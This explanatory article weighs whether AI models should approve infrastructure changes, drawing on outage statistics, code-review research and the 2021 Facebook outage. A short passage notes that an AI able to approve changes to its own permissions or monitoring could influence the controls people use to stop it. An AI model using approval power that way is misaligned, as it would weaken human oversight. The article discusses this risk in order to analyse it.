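# Should AI systems approve changes to the infrastructure they and others run on?

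## What it means to approve a change to running infrastructure

Online services run on infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks, databases and software that together answer a user's request. Engineers constantly make changes to it. A change is any alteration to the code, configuration, data, permissions or hardware of a running service, including a maintenance command typed by hand. Engineers call the live systems that real users depend on "production". Approval is the decision to let a change take effect in production, and it comes before the change does. The approver is whoever or whatever makes that decision, which can be a person, a fixed rule or an AI model.

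The decision matters because changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its book on running large services. Organisations have traditionally left approval to people, but by the spring of 2026 several software companies had handed part of it to language models, the same kind of AI that now writes much of their code.

### One change from start to finish

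Suppose an online shop's order service allows up five seconds for each attempt to connect to its database, and an engineer wants to cut that limit, called a timeout, to 200 milliseconds. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, explains why the number is hard to choose. If it is too high, stuck requests hold on to memory and connections until the server runs out. A timeout that is too low makes the program give up on attempts that would have succeeded and try again, and the added load can turn a slight database slowdown into a complete outage. Amazon's engineers choose a rate of false timeouts they can accept, such as 0.1%, and find the time within which 99.9% of requests finish. If 99.9% of the shop's connections open within 180 milliseconds, a 200-millisecond timeout looks safe.

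The engineer edits one line of a configuration file. The diff, the set of lines a change adds, removes or alters, shows the value 5000 replaced by 200. (Engineers at Meta also call the whole change they submit for review a diff.) The engineer then opens a pull request, a request to merge the edit into the team's shared files, and a colleague reads it.

In a 2020 article, Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon, described what such a colleague looks for. AWS (2021) reprinted the article in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. The sample checklist covers new tests, whether existing monitoring will catch trouble, and whether the team can undo the change without problems. A reviewer can see little of this in the diff, and can't see what a timeout's timer includes, which matters most for a timeout. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that caused no regular trouble, except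 that a few requests failed whenever new servers went into service. The timer included the time to set up a new secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds, while servers already running reused old connections. This was a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until a later change or event triggers it.

Automatic tests come next. Unit tests at Amazon typically replace the database with a simulation, so they cannot reveal how long a real connection takes. Integration tests call the real database in a test environment. Google's *Canarying Releases* points out that test environments never match production completely and that some defects will get through. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, reports that Google's reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs.

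If the tests pass and the colleague approves, the change can be released. At Amazon, the colleague's approval is normally the last human approval. Merging the change starts a pipeline, an automated sequence that builds, tests and releases it. Other organisations keep a manual approval just before production. AWS calls the process "continuous delivery" if it includes this step and "continuous deployment" if it does not.

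The pipeline releases the change to a small part of the system and widens the release only if that part stays healthy, which is called a staged rollout. Liguori describes a rollout that starts with "one box", often a single machine, which takes at most ten percent of a region's requests for at least an hour. The change then goes to a quiet region, with a wait of at least 12 hours, then to a busy region, and then to groups of regions. It typically reaches all of them in four or five business days. The aim is to limit the blast radius, which is how much of a service, and how many users, a bad change can affect. In Google's guide, a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%.

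That sum works for faults that stay on the machines that received the change. A short timeout on one machine might affect the others, because that machine sends its retries to the database they all use. Retries also multiply when services call one another. In an AWS example, five services in a chain each try three times, and the database at the end receives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times its normal load.

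During a release, alarms monitor error rates, delays and processor use. If one fires, the deployment system performs a rollback, returning the service to its state before the change, often before the engineer on call has started work on the problem. If the change had cut a setting from five seconds to 200 milliseconds, rollback restores the five seconds and most of the trouble ends. Rollback is much harder when the change has already written data in a format the old version cannot read. After a serious incident, the team writes a postmortem, which explains what happened, why, and what the team will fix.

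An override is any means by which a person stops, reverses or replaces an automatic decision. For instance, Amazon's pipelines block new releases while an alarm is active, but developers can override the block to ship the repair. Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses the normal controls and leaves a record for later review. The pipeline and the deployment system belong to the control plane, the systems that configure and manage other systems rather than serve users directly. Control planes can also fail. If the shop's deployment system kept its own records in the database that the new timeout had made unreachable, it could not roll back the change. This is a circular dependency, in which a system's repair or approval depends on something that needs that same system.

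### Writer, approver and executor

The engineer wrote the timeout change, the colleague approved it and the pipeline executed it. Formal processes define such roles explicitly. WashU IT, the technology department of a US university, names a requester, an implementer and testers for each change, plus a board that assesses the risk. These roles reflect separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not approve it. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, describes this rule as a common regulatory requirement, meant to ensure that no individual controls a process from end to end.

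An AI can hold any of these roles. When it only writes the change, the old rule still applies, but it also covers the person who asked for the change. On GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, an engineer can ask Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, to write a change as an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as giving advice. GitHub in effect treats the engineer as a co-author. The engineer may approve the change, but if the project requires approvals, the engineer's does not count and someone else must approve it.

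At the software company Ona, a bot approves low-risk changes, but a human still clicks the merge button, as Stark describes. At the customer-service company Intercom, AI both writes and approves changes. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, and over 19% get automatic approval with no human reviewer. At the web-hosting company Vercel, AI both approves and executes changes. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that one agent reviews and merges that 58%.

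An agent with all three roles would notice slow connections, settle on 200 milliseconds, approve its own diff and release it. A company could split the work between two accounts running the same model. That might technically satisfy separation of duties, but it probably wouldn't serve its purpose, since both agents could overlook the connection set-up time for the same reason.

### From advisory boards to peer review

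Formal change approval dates back to the mainframe era. Packt's *Delving into the origins of many service management aspects* traces one line of descent from IBM's management standards of the early 1980s to ITIL, the IT Infrastructure Library, a widely used body of practice for running IT services. Continuous Delivery (2010), a website on release methods, describes ITIL's categories of change. A normal change starts with a written request. A change advisory board accepts or rejects it, or senior management does in costlier and riskier cases. A standard change is a routine, low-risk type of change that the organisation has authorised in advance, so somebody close to the work can approve each instance. Emergency changes are a separate category.

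ITIL allows a board to approve changes electronically, with only the relevant members taking part, so approval never had to be slow. But many large organisations took several days or more to approve each change. The Register (2016) described boards that met monthly to go through a huge pile of changes while the business wanted to release software every week.

Peer review developed separately, among programmers. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) traces it to 1976, when Michael Fagan formalised code inspection, in which the author and reviewers met in one room to look for defects. Open-source projects later circulated proposed edits by e-mail, and dedicated review tools and the pull request followed. An early Google employee told the researchers that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review has therefore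 served purposes beyond catching faults, and if a model takes over the reading, a second human may no longer stay informed about the system.

As releases sped up, approval moved from the boards to the teams. DORA now recommends that peer review, backed by automated tests, serve as the separation of duties, and that boards focus on coordination and larger business trade-offs. Coding agents have since put peer review under strain too. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that at the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after engineers adopted coding agents.

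### What a model adds, and four degrees of involvement

Machines approved changes long before language models did. Every test that lets the timeout edit continue is a small approval, and so is every alarm that doesn't fire and so lets the rollout widen. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that compares key measurements during a release and evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The release may then continue, roll back or alert a human.

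All these checks measure something and compare it with a limit that people set. Only a human reader used to look at the diff and judge whether 200 milliseconds was sensible, but now a model can do this instead. A model might take the connection set-up time into account even though nobody wrote a test for it. However, an engineer can tell from reading a threshold what it will let through, and nobody can predict that for a model.

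AI involvement in approval comes in four degrees:

1. The AI advises a human. By default Copilot leaves comments on a pull request, and GitHub does not count its review towards the required approvals.
2. The AI approves a low-risk class of changes and people decide the rest. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this option in September 2026. It is off unless an administrator turns it on, and the administrator can restrict it to chosen file paths.
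3. The AI approves everything and humans check afterwards. There is a human precedent in open-source projects, some of which let trusted contributors commit first and receive review later.
4. The AI approves and executes, so that no person acts between the writing of a change and its release.

Real arrangements mix these. Vercel's agent approves and executes changes, but only those classed as low-risk. Vercel first had the model classify changes without any effect on the work, and spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. Engineers then saw the labels and could mark them as wrong. Vercel began automatically approving changes labeled "low" only after these two stages.

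A good deal depends on who defines the class. With GitHub's file paths, a person defines it in advance, much as ITIL's standard changes require. At Vercel the model assigns the risk label itself, so when it labels a change wrongly, it also makes the approval decision wrongly. The timeout edit is hard to classify under either method because it changes only one line in a configuration file but can affect every customer.

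Checking afterwards has a different weakness, which is that it may happen too late. Intercom's code is in production 12 minutes after merging, on average, so a person who checks a change the next morning finds that all users have had it overnight. In Amazon's slower pipeline, the same change would still be far from reaching most regions.

### Two errors with different costs

An approver can let through a change that causes harm (a false approval) or hold back one that would have been harmless (a false rejection). The harm from a bad release depends on how many users it affects and how severe the disruption is, according to slides from a 2017 USENIX conference for reliability engineers, which list lost revenue, lost trust, broken contracts and engineers' time among the penalties. A false rejection mostly causes delay. AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery* reports that Amazon's code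 once took 16 days on average to go from check-in to production, and that for almost 14 of them it was waiting for people to start builds, run tests and perform releases.

How sure an approver must be that a change is safe depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the change is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful change through, and D the cost of holding back a harmless one. Approval is cheaper on average when p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, that is, when p is below D / (D + H). If a delay costs $100 and an outage costs $1 million, the approver should allow the change only if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 10,000. If a staged rollout confines the damage to 5% of users, and the cost to $50,000, the limit rises to about 1 in 500. Good rollout and rollback therefore allow an approver, human or AI, to be less certain. Urgency also raises the limit.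 If a security hole is open and delay would also cost $50,000, the limit is 1 in 2. Amazon's pipelines can shorten their waiting times in such cases, but only after its most senior engineers have examined the change.

People also tend to notice false approvals, through alarms and complaints. They rarely notice false rejections, because nobody learns that the rejected change was fine. This makes approvers ever more cautious. Google's book describes how operations staff add a check for every problem that ever caused an outage, and developers respond by relabelling launches as "flag flips" or "incremental updates" to avoid the checks. Google's remedy is an error budget. A service with a promised availability of 99.99% may fail for the remaining 0.01% of the time, about 13 minutes in a quarter. Teams can use those minutes for risky releases, and once they are gone, releases may stop until the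 quarter ends.

The question is therefore which changes an AI could review without rejecting too many good ones or approving bad ones that a rollout couldn't contain or people couldn't reverse. This is harder to answer when a change affects the infrastructure the AI itself runs on. If the approving model depended on the shop's database, a bad timeout could stop the model from working just when someone needed it to approve the repair. An AI that could approve changes to its own permissions or monitoring would also influence the controls people use to stop it.

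## How often changes cause outages, and whether review prevents them

The 70% figure comes from a single sentence in the opening chapter of Google's 2016 book. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded the company's reliability engineering team, wrote the chapter and gave no sample, time period or definition of an outage. Roth (2015) also wrote, in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, that most outages of Google's services result from deploying a change, but gave no number.

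The closest thing to supporting data came later, in *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to Google's second book on the subject. It summarises a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new program code ("binary pushes") triggered 37% of the outages and configuration pushes another 31%, or 68% in total. Google doesn't connect this figure with the 70%, but both presumably come from the same records. Changes in user behaviour triggered 9% and hardware only 2%. The appendix lists only the top eight triggers, but their shares add up to 100%, so Google probably calculated the shares without rarer triggers. If so, the true share of pushes would be a little lower.

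The share also depends on what counts as a change. Elsewhere, Sloss's chapter counts a new type of user traffic as a change. Including user behaviour raises the share from 68% to 77%, and adding changes at outside service providers raises it to 82%. The 68% figure is better suited to a question about approval, because user traffic doesn't go through an approval process.

The 70% figure is a fair summary of one company's experience in the 2010s, but later writers have made it sound firmer than that. *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes it as a result of research by Google. Bunschoten's own count of Google's incidents gives a lower share.

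### Why other counts come out lower

Bunschoten downloaded 979 incident reports from Google's public status site in May 2025 and kept the 258 that used the phrase "root cause". Overload accounted for 57 of them, code defects for 53, faulty configuration for 44, causes outside the software (such as a power loss) for 38, and incompatible software versions for 10. The other 56 were too vague to classify. Code, configuration and version faults are the most likely to have come from a change, and together they account for 107 reports, which is 41% of the 258, or 53% of those that could be classified. These counts are rough because Bunschoten labelled only 50 reports by hand and had a language model sort the rest from a few sentences each. In testing, the model's categories matched the hand labels 88% of the time.

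Earlier studies drew on other records. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 news stories and public postmortems about popular internet services. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed serious failures in the networks within and between Google's data centres. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) examined incidents in Facebook's networks. In *Incidents*, an engineer at a large company sorted a sample of the company's incidents by trigger.

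| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Thousands of internal postmortems, 2010–2017 | Triggers | Code releases 37%, configuration 31% |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 unplanned outages at 32 services, 2009–2015 | Root causes, where known | Upgrades 16%, network faults 15%, bugs 15%, configuration 10% |
| Govindan and colleagues | Over 100 high-impact failures in Google's networks | Work in progress when the failure began | A large number during network management operations |
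| Meza and colleagues | Incidents inside Facebook's data-centre networks, 2011–2018 | Root causes | Maintenance 17%, hardware 13%, misconfiguration 13%, bugs 12%, undetermined 29% |
| Bunschoten | 258 public Google incident reports | Root causes | Overload 22%, unclear 22%, code defects 21%, configuration 17% |
| *Incidents* | Incidents at one large company | Share of total impact, by trigger | Changes about a third, half of that from software deployments |

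Much of the spread comes from mixing up triggers and root causes. Google's postmortem template records both. In one set of its postmortems, pushes triggered 68% of outages, and the leading root causes were software (41%), failures of the development process (20%) and complex system behaviour (17%). An outage caused by a buggy release counts as a push among the triggers and as software among the root causes. Gunawi's and Meza's categories combine triggers and root causes in a single list, so an upgrade that delivers a bug could fall under either heading.

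Missing information also lowers the share. A company's own engineers can usually work out what happened, but 721 of the 979 reports Bunschoten downloaded don't contain the words "root cause". Bunschoten also suspects companies under-report embarrassing incidents.

Another reason the figure in *Incidents* differs is that it measures impact. If a company's bad changes are frequent but its engineers reverse them within minutes, changes will account for most of its outages but a much smaller share of the damage. Networks also differ from other services because they contain a lot of equipment that wears out or breaks without anyone touching it. Hardware caused 13% of the incidents in Facebook's networks but triggered only 2% of the outages in Google's postmortems.

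The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular company. Still, in every study that breaks down the causes, changes and the faults they introduce are together the most common known cause.

### Triggers and latent defects

One outage at Microsoft in November 2026 would fit several of the table's headings. In July the company had updated the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its e-mail and office service. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect that, under heavy load, made parts of a Windows process compete for a lock that only one of them can hold at a time, until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The problem gets worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft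 had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together triggered the defect on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had shifted onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says that without the defect the service would have coped with all three at once. Instead, each server that stopped responding passed its traffic to the next, which failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

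An investigator could list the cause of this outage as the July update, the maintenance, the traffic shift or the load. Bunschoten's rules would classify it as a code defect, because they don't count a case as "overload" if heavy traffic merely exposed a bug.

The mistaken approval was the one in July, which let the defect through on test results that looked fine. The November maintenance would have been harmless on sound servers. A more careful reading of the diff might have helped in July but probably not in November. Load tests on the newer machines would likely have helped more than closer review in either month. Rollback, the usual way to limit the damage from a mistaken approval, also failed. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, explained that it could not quickly revert a bug several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

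Some outages happen even though the operator changed nothing just before them. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a regional outage at Google in March 2020, when a shift in traffic patterns triggered an unknown bug in a network device. Google used the same model and version across the network, so the bug was present throughout it.

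Bunschoten's data give a rough idea of how common delayed failures are. The model used phrases such as "due to a recent change" to classify whether each fault came to light soon after it arose. It classified 43 of the 53 code defects and 33 of the 44 configuration errors this way. The remaining 21 incidents, about a fifth, either surfaced late or had no clear timing in the report. A staged rollout that lasts a few days could plausibly catch many of the faults that surface quickly, but it would miss a defect that appears only after three months and under particular conditions.

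### Most outages follow a change, but few changes cause an outage

Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes a year and has 20 outages, and changes cause 14 of them (70%). The average change then has a 14 in 100,000 chance of causing an outage, or about 1 in 7,000. That is slightly too risky to approve under the limit of 1 in 10,000 that follows from a $100 delay and a $1 million outage, but well within the limit of 1 in 500 that applies when a staged rollout confines the damage to 5% of users.

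A long record of success can also mislead an approver. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours after its communications network became unstable. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two incompatible types of router and said that a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). It had already moved thousands of sites from copper to fibre, largely without interruption, so anyone judging by that record would have approved one more. The cause remains in dispute, and the maker of the router where the trouble began says the device worked as its installer had configured it.

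Because harmful changes are so rare, even an excellent reviewer will mostly stop harmless ones. In the company above, a reviewer, human or AI, who recognises 90% of harmful changes and wrongly holds back only 1% of the rest would stop about 13 of the 14 harmful changes, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. The models that Meta and others have built to predict harmful changes have the same problem. At $100 per delay, the false rejections would cost $100,000 a year, which is worthwhile if the reviewer prevents a dozen outages at $1 million each. But it is hard to keep people attentive when 79 of every 80 warnings are false.

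Approvers are also hard to evaluate because these outages are rare. If a new approver halved the number of harmful changes, the company would expect 7 such outages the next year instead of 14. But if outages occur independently, there would be about a 3% chance of seeing 7 or fewer even if the approver made no difference. So 100,000 changes are barely enough to show that an approver has halved the risk, and a trial on a few hundred could show almost nothing about its effect on outages.

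### How well human approval works

The best-known evidence on formal approval comes from the DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) surveys. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), which covers four years of these surveys, found that approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. The book concluded that it was worse than having no approval process at all.

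In DORA's 2019 survey, respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group for software delivery. DORA again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

Survey data like these can't show what causes what. An organisation with fragile systems may set up a board precisely because its changes keep failing, which would hide any good the board does. DORA suggests instead that slow approval contributes to failures by encouraging teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong and harder to diagnose. Both could be true. But if boards were stopping a large share of harmful changes, one would expect some sign of it in the failure rates, and DORA looked twice and found none.

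DORA's failure rates are much higher than 1 in 7,000. In 2019 the lowest-performing group reported that 46–60% of its changes failed, compared with 0–15% for the other groups. DORA counts any release that degrades the service and needs a repair, including problems too minor to call an outage. One release may also bundle many edits, and the rates are respondents' estimates.

Peer review has a better reputation than boards, though most of what it finds would never cause an outage. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 defects that reviewers had found in industrial and student code. About 75% made the code harder to understand or modify but did not affect what the software visibly did. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied review at Microsoft, where developers and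 managers said they did it mainly to find defects. Of the 570 review comments the study classified, 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, and 29% suggested improvements to the code.

Still, some evidence suggests that review reduces defects. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compared components within three open-source projects and estimated that those whose reviews drew little participation had up to five additional defects after release. This is also a correlation, and the study counted defects rather than outages.

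Nobody in these studies counted the outages that review prevented, and they would be hard to count. When a colleague spots a dangerous timeout and the engineer fixes it, no outage follows and no postmortem records the catch. The 70% describes only the changes that got past whatever review there was. It would be the same at a company whose reviewers stop nine in ten harmful changes as at one whose reviewers stop none, provided that the ratio of change-related outages to other outages was the same at both.

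Engineers can also misjudge a change. Walcer and colleagues recall a change to YouTube's caching configuration that its engineers were "pretty sure" would do no harm. It disabled the service for 13 minutes, and they think a staged rollout could have stopped it before it had a global impact. Google's book argues for automating rollouts, fault detection and rollback because people tire, grow careless about familiar things and stop paying attention to repetitive work. The argument is convincing for those tasks, but it doesn't show that a machine is better at judging whether a change makes sense.

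An AI approver may have a fairly low human standard to beat, at least for routine changes, because reviewers of those changes mostly comment on code quality. It is uncertain how low that standard is, since nobody knows how many serious faults reviewers catch.

### The cost of not changing

Holding changes back can cause outages. In March 2022 Google's engineers removed every use of a field from the code, then removed the field from a payments database. One part of the system received new releases slowly, so its live version was still using the field. Customers could not complete transactions, and the organisers of a Pokémon GO event had to postpone it. Walcer and colleagues conclude that long gaps between releases make it very hard to tell whether a change is safe.

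Delaying a change is even riskier when it fixes a security flaw, and by late 2026 AI was finding large numbers of these flaws. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. If every fix had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking something at a given organisation, 170 fixes would cause at least one failure 16% of the time, and 1,400 fixes 75% of the time. This calculation assumes people stay equally careful, but they probably become less careful under such a load. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time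 to test each update fully.

Some of the outages of November 2026 seem to have come from this rush to patch, but the evidence varies a good deal from case to case. It is strongest for the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost an internal network for classified information on 17 November during scheduled maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that an alert in October had set off a wave of patching. The article quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patches, and that this had happened at the NSA.

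The evidence that patches caused the outages is weaker for the banks. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and did not mention patches. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the banking outages to badly applied patches, and Stanciuc cites a newspaper report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives had told Congress the same.

On what is known so far, the two largest disruptions don't fit the explanation that patching AI-discovered vulnerabilities caused the outages. L3Harris traced the ground stop to routers and a new circuit. Microsoft's outage began with a July update, and the company denied that AI or agents were responsible, though it has not explained what the update was meant to fix. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) nevertheless describes a growing belief in Washington that patching contributed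 to the whole series. Clayton called the incidents unrelated, while Representative James Walkinshaw told him they were no coincidence, because everyone was "frantically patching systems". Both could be right if the same pressure led separate organisations to make separate mistakes.

People seem to have kept approving much of this work without being able to examine what they approved. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects, and that the AI that found the flaw may lack information about what else the fix will break. If so, replacing the person with a second model would speed up approvals without supplying the missing information. Any approver, human or AI, would need data on which systems depend on the one being patched.

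Slower patching gives attackers more time to study a published fix and exploit the flaw wherever it remains open. Representative Jim Himes accepted that faster patching might mean more outages but still called the pace vital. Steinhauer compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. It is unclear how much the rush in November improved safety. Officials told Congress they had seen no sign of adversaries exploiting the time that patching takes, which could mean that the rush worked or that a few more days of testing would have added little risk.

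## The Facebook outage of October 2021, when an automatic checker failed

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours after a bug in an automatic checker let through a harmful maintenance command. Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice president of infrastructure, explained the outage the next day. The company, now called Meta, has said little more about the cause since then.

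### How one command disconnected the data centres

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private network called the backbone, which has tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers often take part of it offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router, a machine that directs traffic. They usually "drain" the equipment first by moving its traffic elsewhere. Draining is normally a safety measure. *Maelstrom* (2018) describes a Facebook system that drains whole data centres and had helped the company recover from over 100 disasters in about four years.

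During routine maintenance on 4 October, a command meant to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone network took down all its connections. Meta's *Overview of Monitoring at Meta* adds that the operation drained every backbone router at once. Facebook had an audit tool that should have stopped the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so. The data centres lost contact with each other and with the rest of the world.

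Facebook has not published the command or the bug. David Geer, who wrote *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* for Communications of the ACM, asked about the audit tool, and a spokesperson replied that the company had nothing further to share. In *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk for reliability engineers, Richard (2022) attributed the outage to configuration changes that came from maintenance commands. An audience member wrote in *My experience at SREcon EMEA 2022* that the talk should have said more about how the incident happened. Outsiders therefore don't know why a command intended to measure the network altered it.

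A tool that checks such commands can't block every removal of capacity, because removing some can let the network carry more traffic. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's backbone as eight parallel networks, called planes, which originally took equal shares of the traffic. In the paper's example, seven planes can each carry 5 units of traffic and the eighth only 3. Because the shares are equal, the weakest plane limits the others, and the whole network can carry 8 × 3 = 24 units without congestion. If engineers drain the weak plane, the other seven can carry 7 × 5 = 35. A checker has to calculate effects like this, and its code can contain mistakes. But it takes no calculation to see that draining all eight planes is a bad idea.

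The loss of the backbone then triggered a safeguard in Facebook's name servers, which are part of the Domain Name System (DNS) and translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of servers. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and an address can't be reached without such a route. Facebook had set up its name servers to withdraw their BGP announcements whenever they could not contact its data centres. With the backbone down, none of them could, so they all withdrew their announcements and became unreachable, even though they were still working.

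The safeguard makes sense when one location has a bad connection, because users are better off with a different one. In Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage*, a researcher points out that it disconnects everything if all the locations have trouble at once. Each location withdrew based on its own connection, and Facebook has not mentioned any limit on how many could withdraw together. Such failures are common enough that *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident*, a post on the engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog, includes "reliability subsystem" among the recurring themes of major cloud incidents.

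*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx, describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service. Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 11:40 a.m. New York time, and ten minutes later its DNS service could no longer find facebook.com. Apps and people kept trying again, so DNS services around the world received 30 times their usual number of queries.

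Users would have lost Facebook even if the name servers had stayed reachable, because the data centres behind them were cut off. The loss of DNS did more to hinder the recovery than to cause the outage.

### Why recovery took about six hours

Facebook's engineers normally manage their routers over the company's own network, which was down. They also had out-of-band access, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main network fails. It failed too, and Facebook has not explained why. A backup connection is only useful if it doesn't depend on what has broken, and this one presumably did.

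Many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages also stopped working because they needed DNS. According to Meta's monitoring engineers, responders could not open any internal system. A New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald reports that Workplace, the company's internal communications platform, also went down, and that some employees used LinkedIn, Zoom and Discord instead.

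The company had to send engineers to the data centres in person. These buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook had deliberately made the routers and other hardware difficult to modify, even for someone standing next to them. It took extra time to activate the secure procedures that let people in and allowed them to work on the machines, and the engineers could confirm what was wrong only after that.

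Evidence is mixed for the popular account that employees were locked out of the data centres because their badges stopped working. The New York Times reported that badges failed at offices and that security engineers could not get to server areas, but it did not say that the badge failures kept them out. Janardhan blamed the security procedures and didn't mention badges.

Cloudflare saw Facebook's routing activity resume at about 5 p.m., and facebook.com could be found again at 5:20. Some users had service by about 5:45, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Facebook begins recovery after major outage kicks users offline*. Facebook gave no breakdown of the six hours, but the name servers were back within about 20 minutes of the routes returning, which suggests that engineers spent most of the outage getting access and finding the fault.

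Janardhan thought much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That may be right for locked buildings and hardened routers, but the argument is weaker for the dependence on DNS, which left engineers without their tools and offered no obvious security benefit.

An AI approver running in those data centres would have been unreachable too, so engineers would have needed break-glass access to make the repair without its approval. OpenAI's engineers lost access to their own systems in a similar way in December 2024.

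### The gradual restart

Facebook still risked further failures after its engineers restored the backbone. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts. If all the services had resumed at once, the sudden rise in demand could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches, the fast temporary stores that keep databases from having to answer every request. The surge of returning users could also have caused new crashes. The engineers therefore brought services back gradually and managed the load as it rose.

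Engineers had practised restarting systems in exercises called "storms", in which Facebook takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline on purpose to see how the rest performs. Janardhan credited these drills with giving engineers the confidence to restart, and no further system-wide failure followed. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, and the drills apparently hadn't prepared engineers to get into the systems when every usual way in was gone.

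The restart was also harder to track than an ordinary one. Tens of thousands of engineers opened the monitoring tools as thousands of systems reconnected, and some of the tools received four to ten times their normal daily peak load. The tools worked poorly for several hours. Anyone approving a repair in that period, human or AI, would have had less information than usual about whether the previous repair had worked.

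After the outage, Meta considered putting a copy of its monitoring on another company's infrastructure. It decided against this partly because engineers would be unfamiliar with the copy in an emergency, and partly because it would be hard to know in advance which data to include. Instead it made the existing systems sturdier. They now have to survive the loss of their largest region, and Meta tests this about once a month by draining them.

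### Whether people trusted the checker too much

A good checker may lead people to issue riskier commands. An engineer who expects software to catch a disastrous mistake has less reason to work out a command's effects beforehand. This could have happened at Facebook, but nothing the company disclosed shows that it did. Janardhan said the company's systems audit such commands to prevent mistakes. He did not say whether anyone had relied on the audits, or whether the maintenance procedure required a second person to look at the command.

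It isn't clear that a person issued the command. Janardhan wrote only that "a command was issued", and Geer took him to mean that the system managing the backbone's capacity had sent it. If so, the people who designed that system might not have built a limit into it because the audit tool was there to catch errors, but this is also a guess.

An account of another incident shows how reassurance can outweigh doubt. In *The Human Toll of Incidents & Ways To Mitigate It*, Lexmond recalls thinking that a colleague's change to an old software framework would probably cause a problem, but approving it because the tests had passed and five similar migrations had succeeded. About ten minutes after the change took effect, the data used to balance traffic between regions disappeared, and some regions became overloaded while others sat idle. Lexmond, who now works at Meta, does not name the company where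 this happened. The tests and good record gave Lexmond false reassurance, and an automatic approver could plausibly have the same effect.

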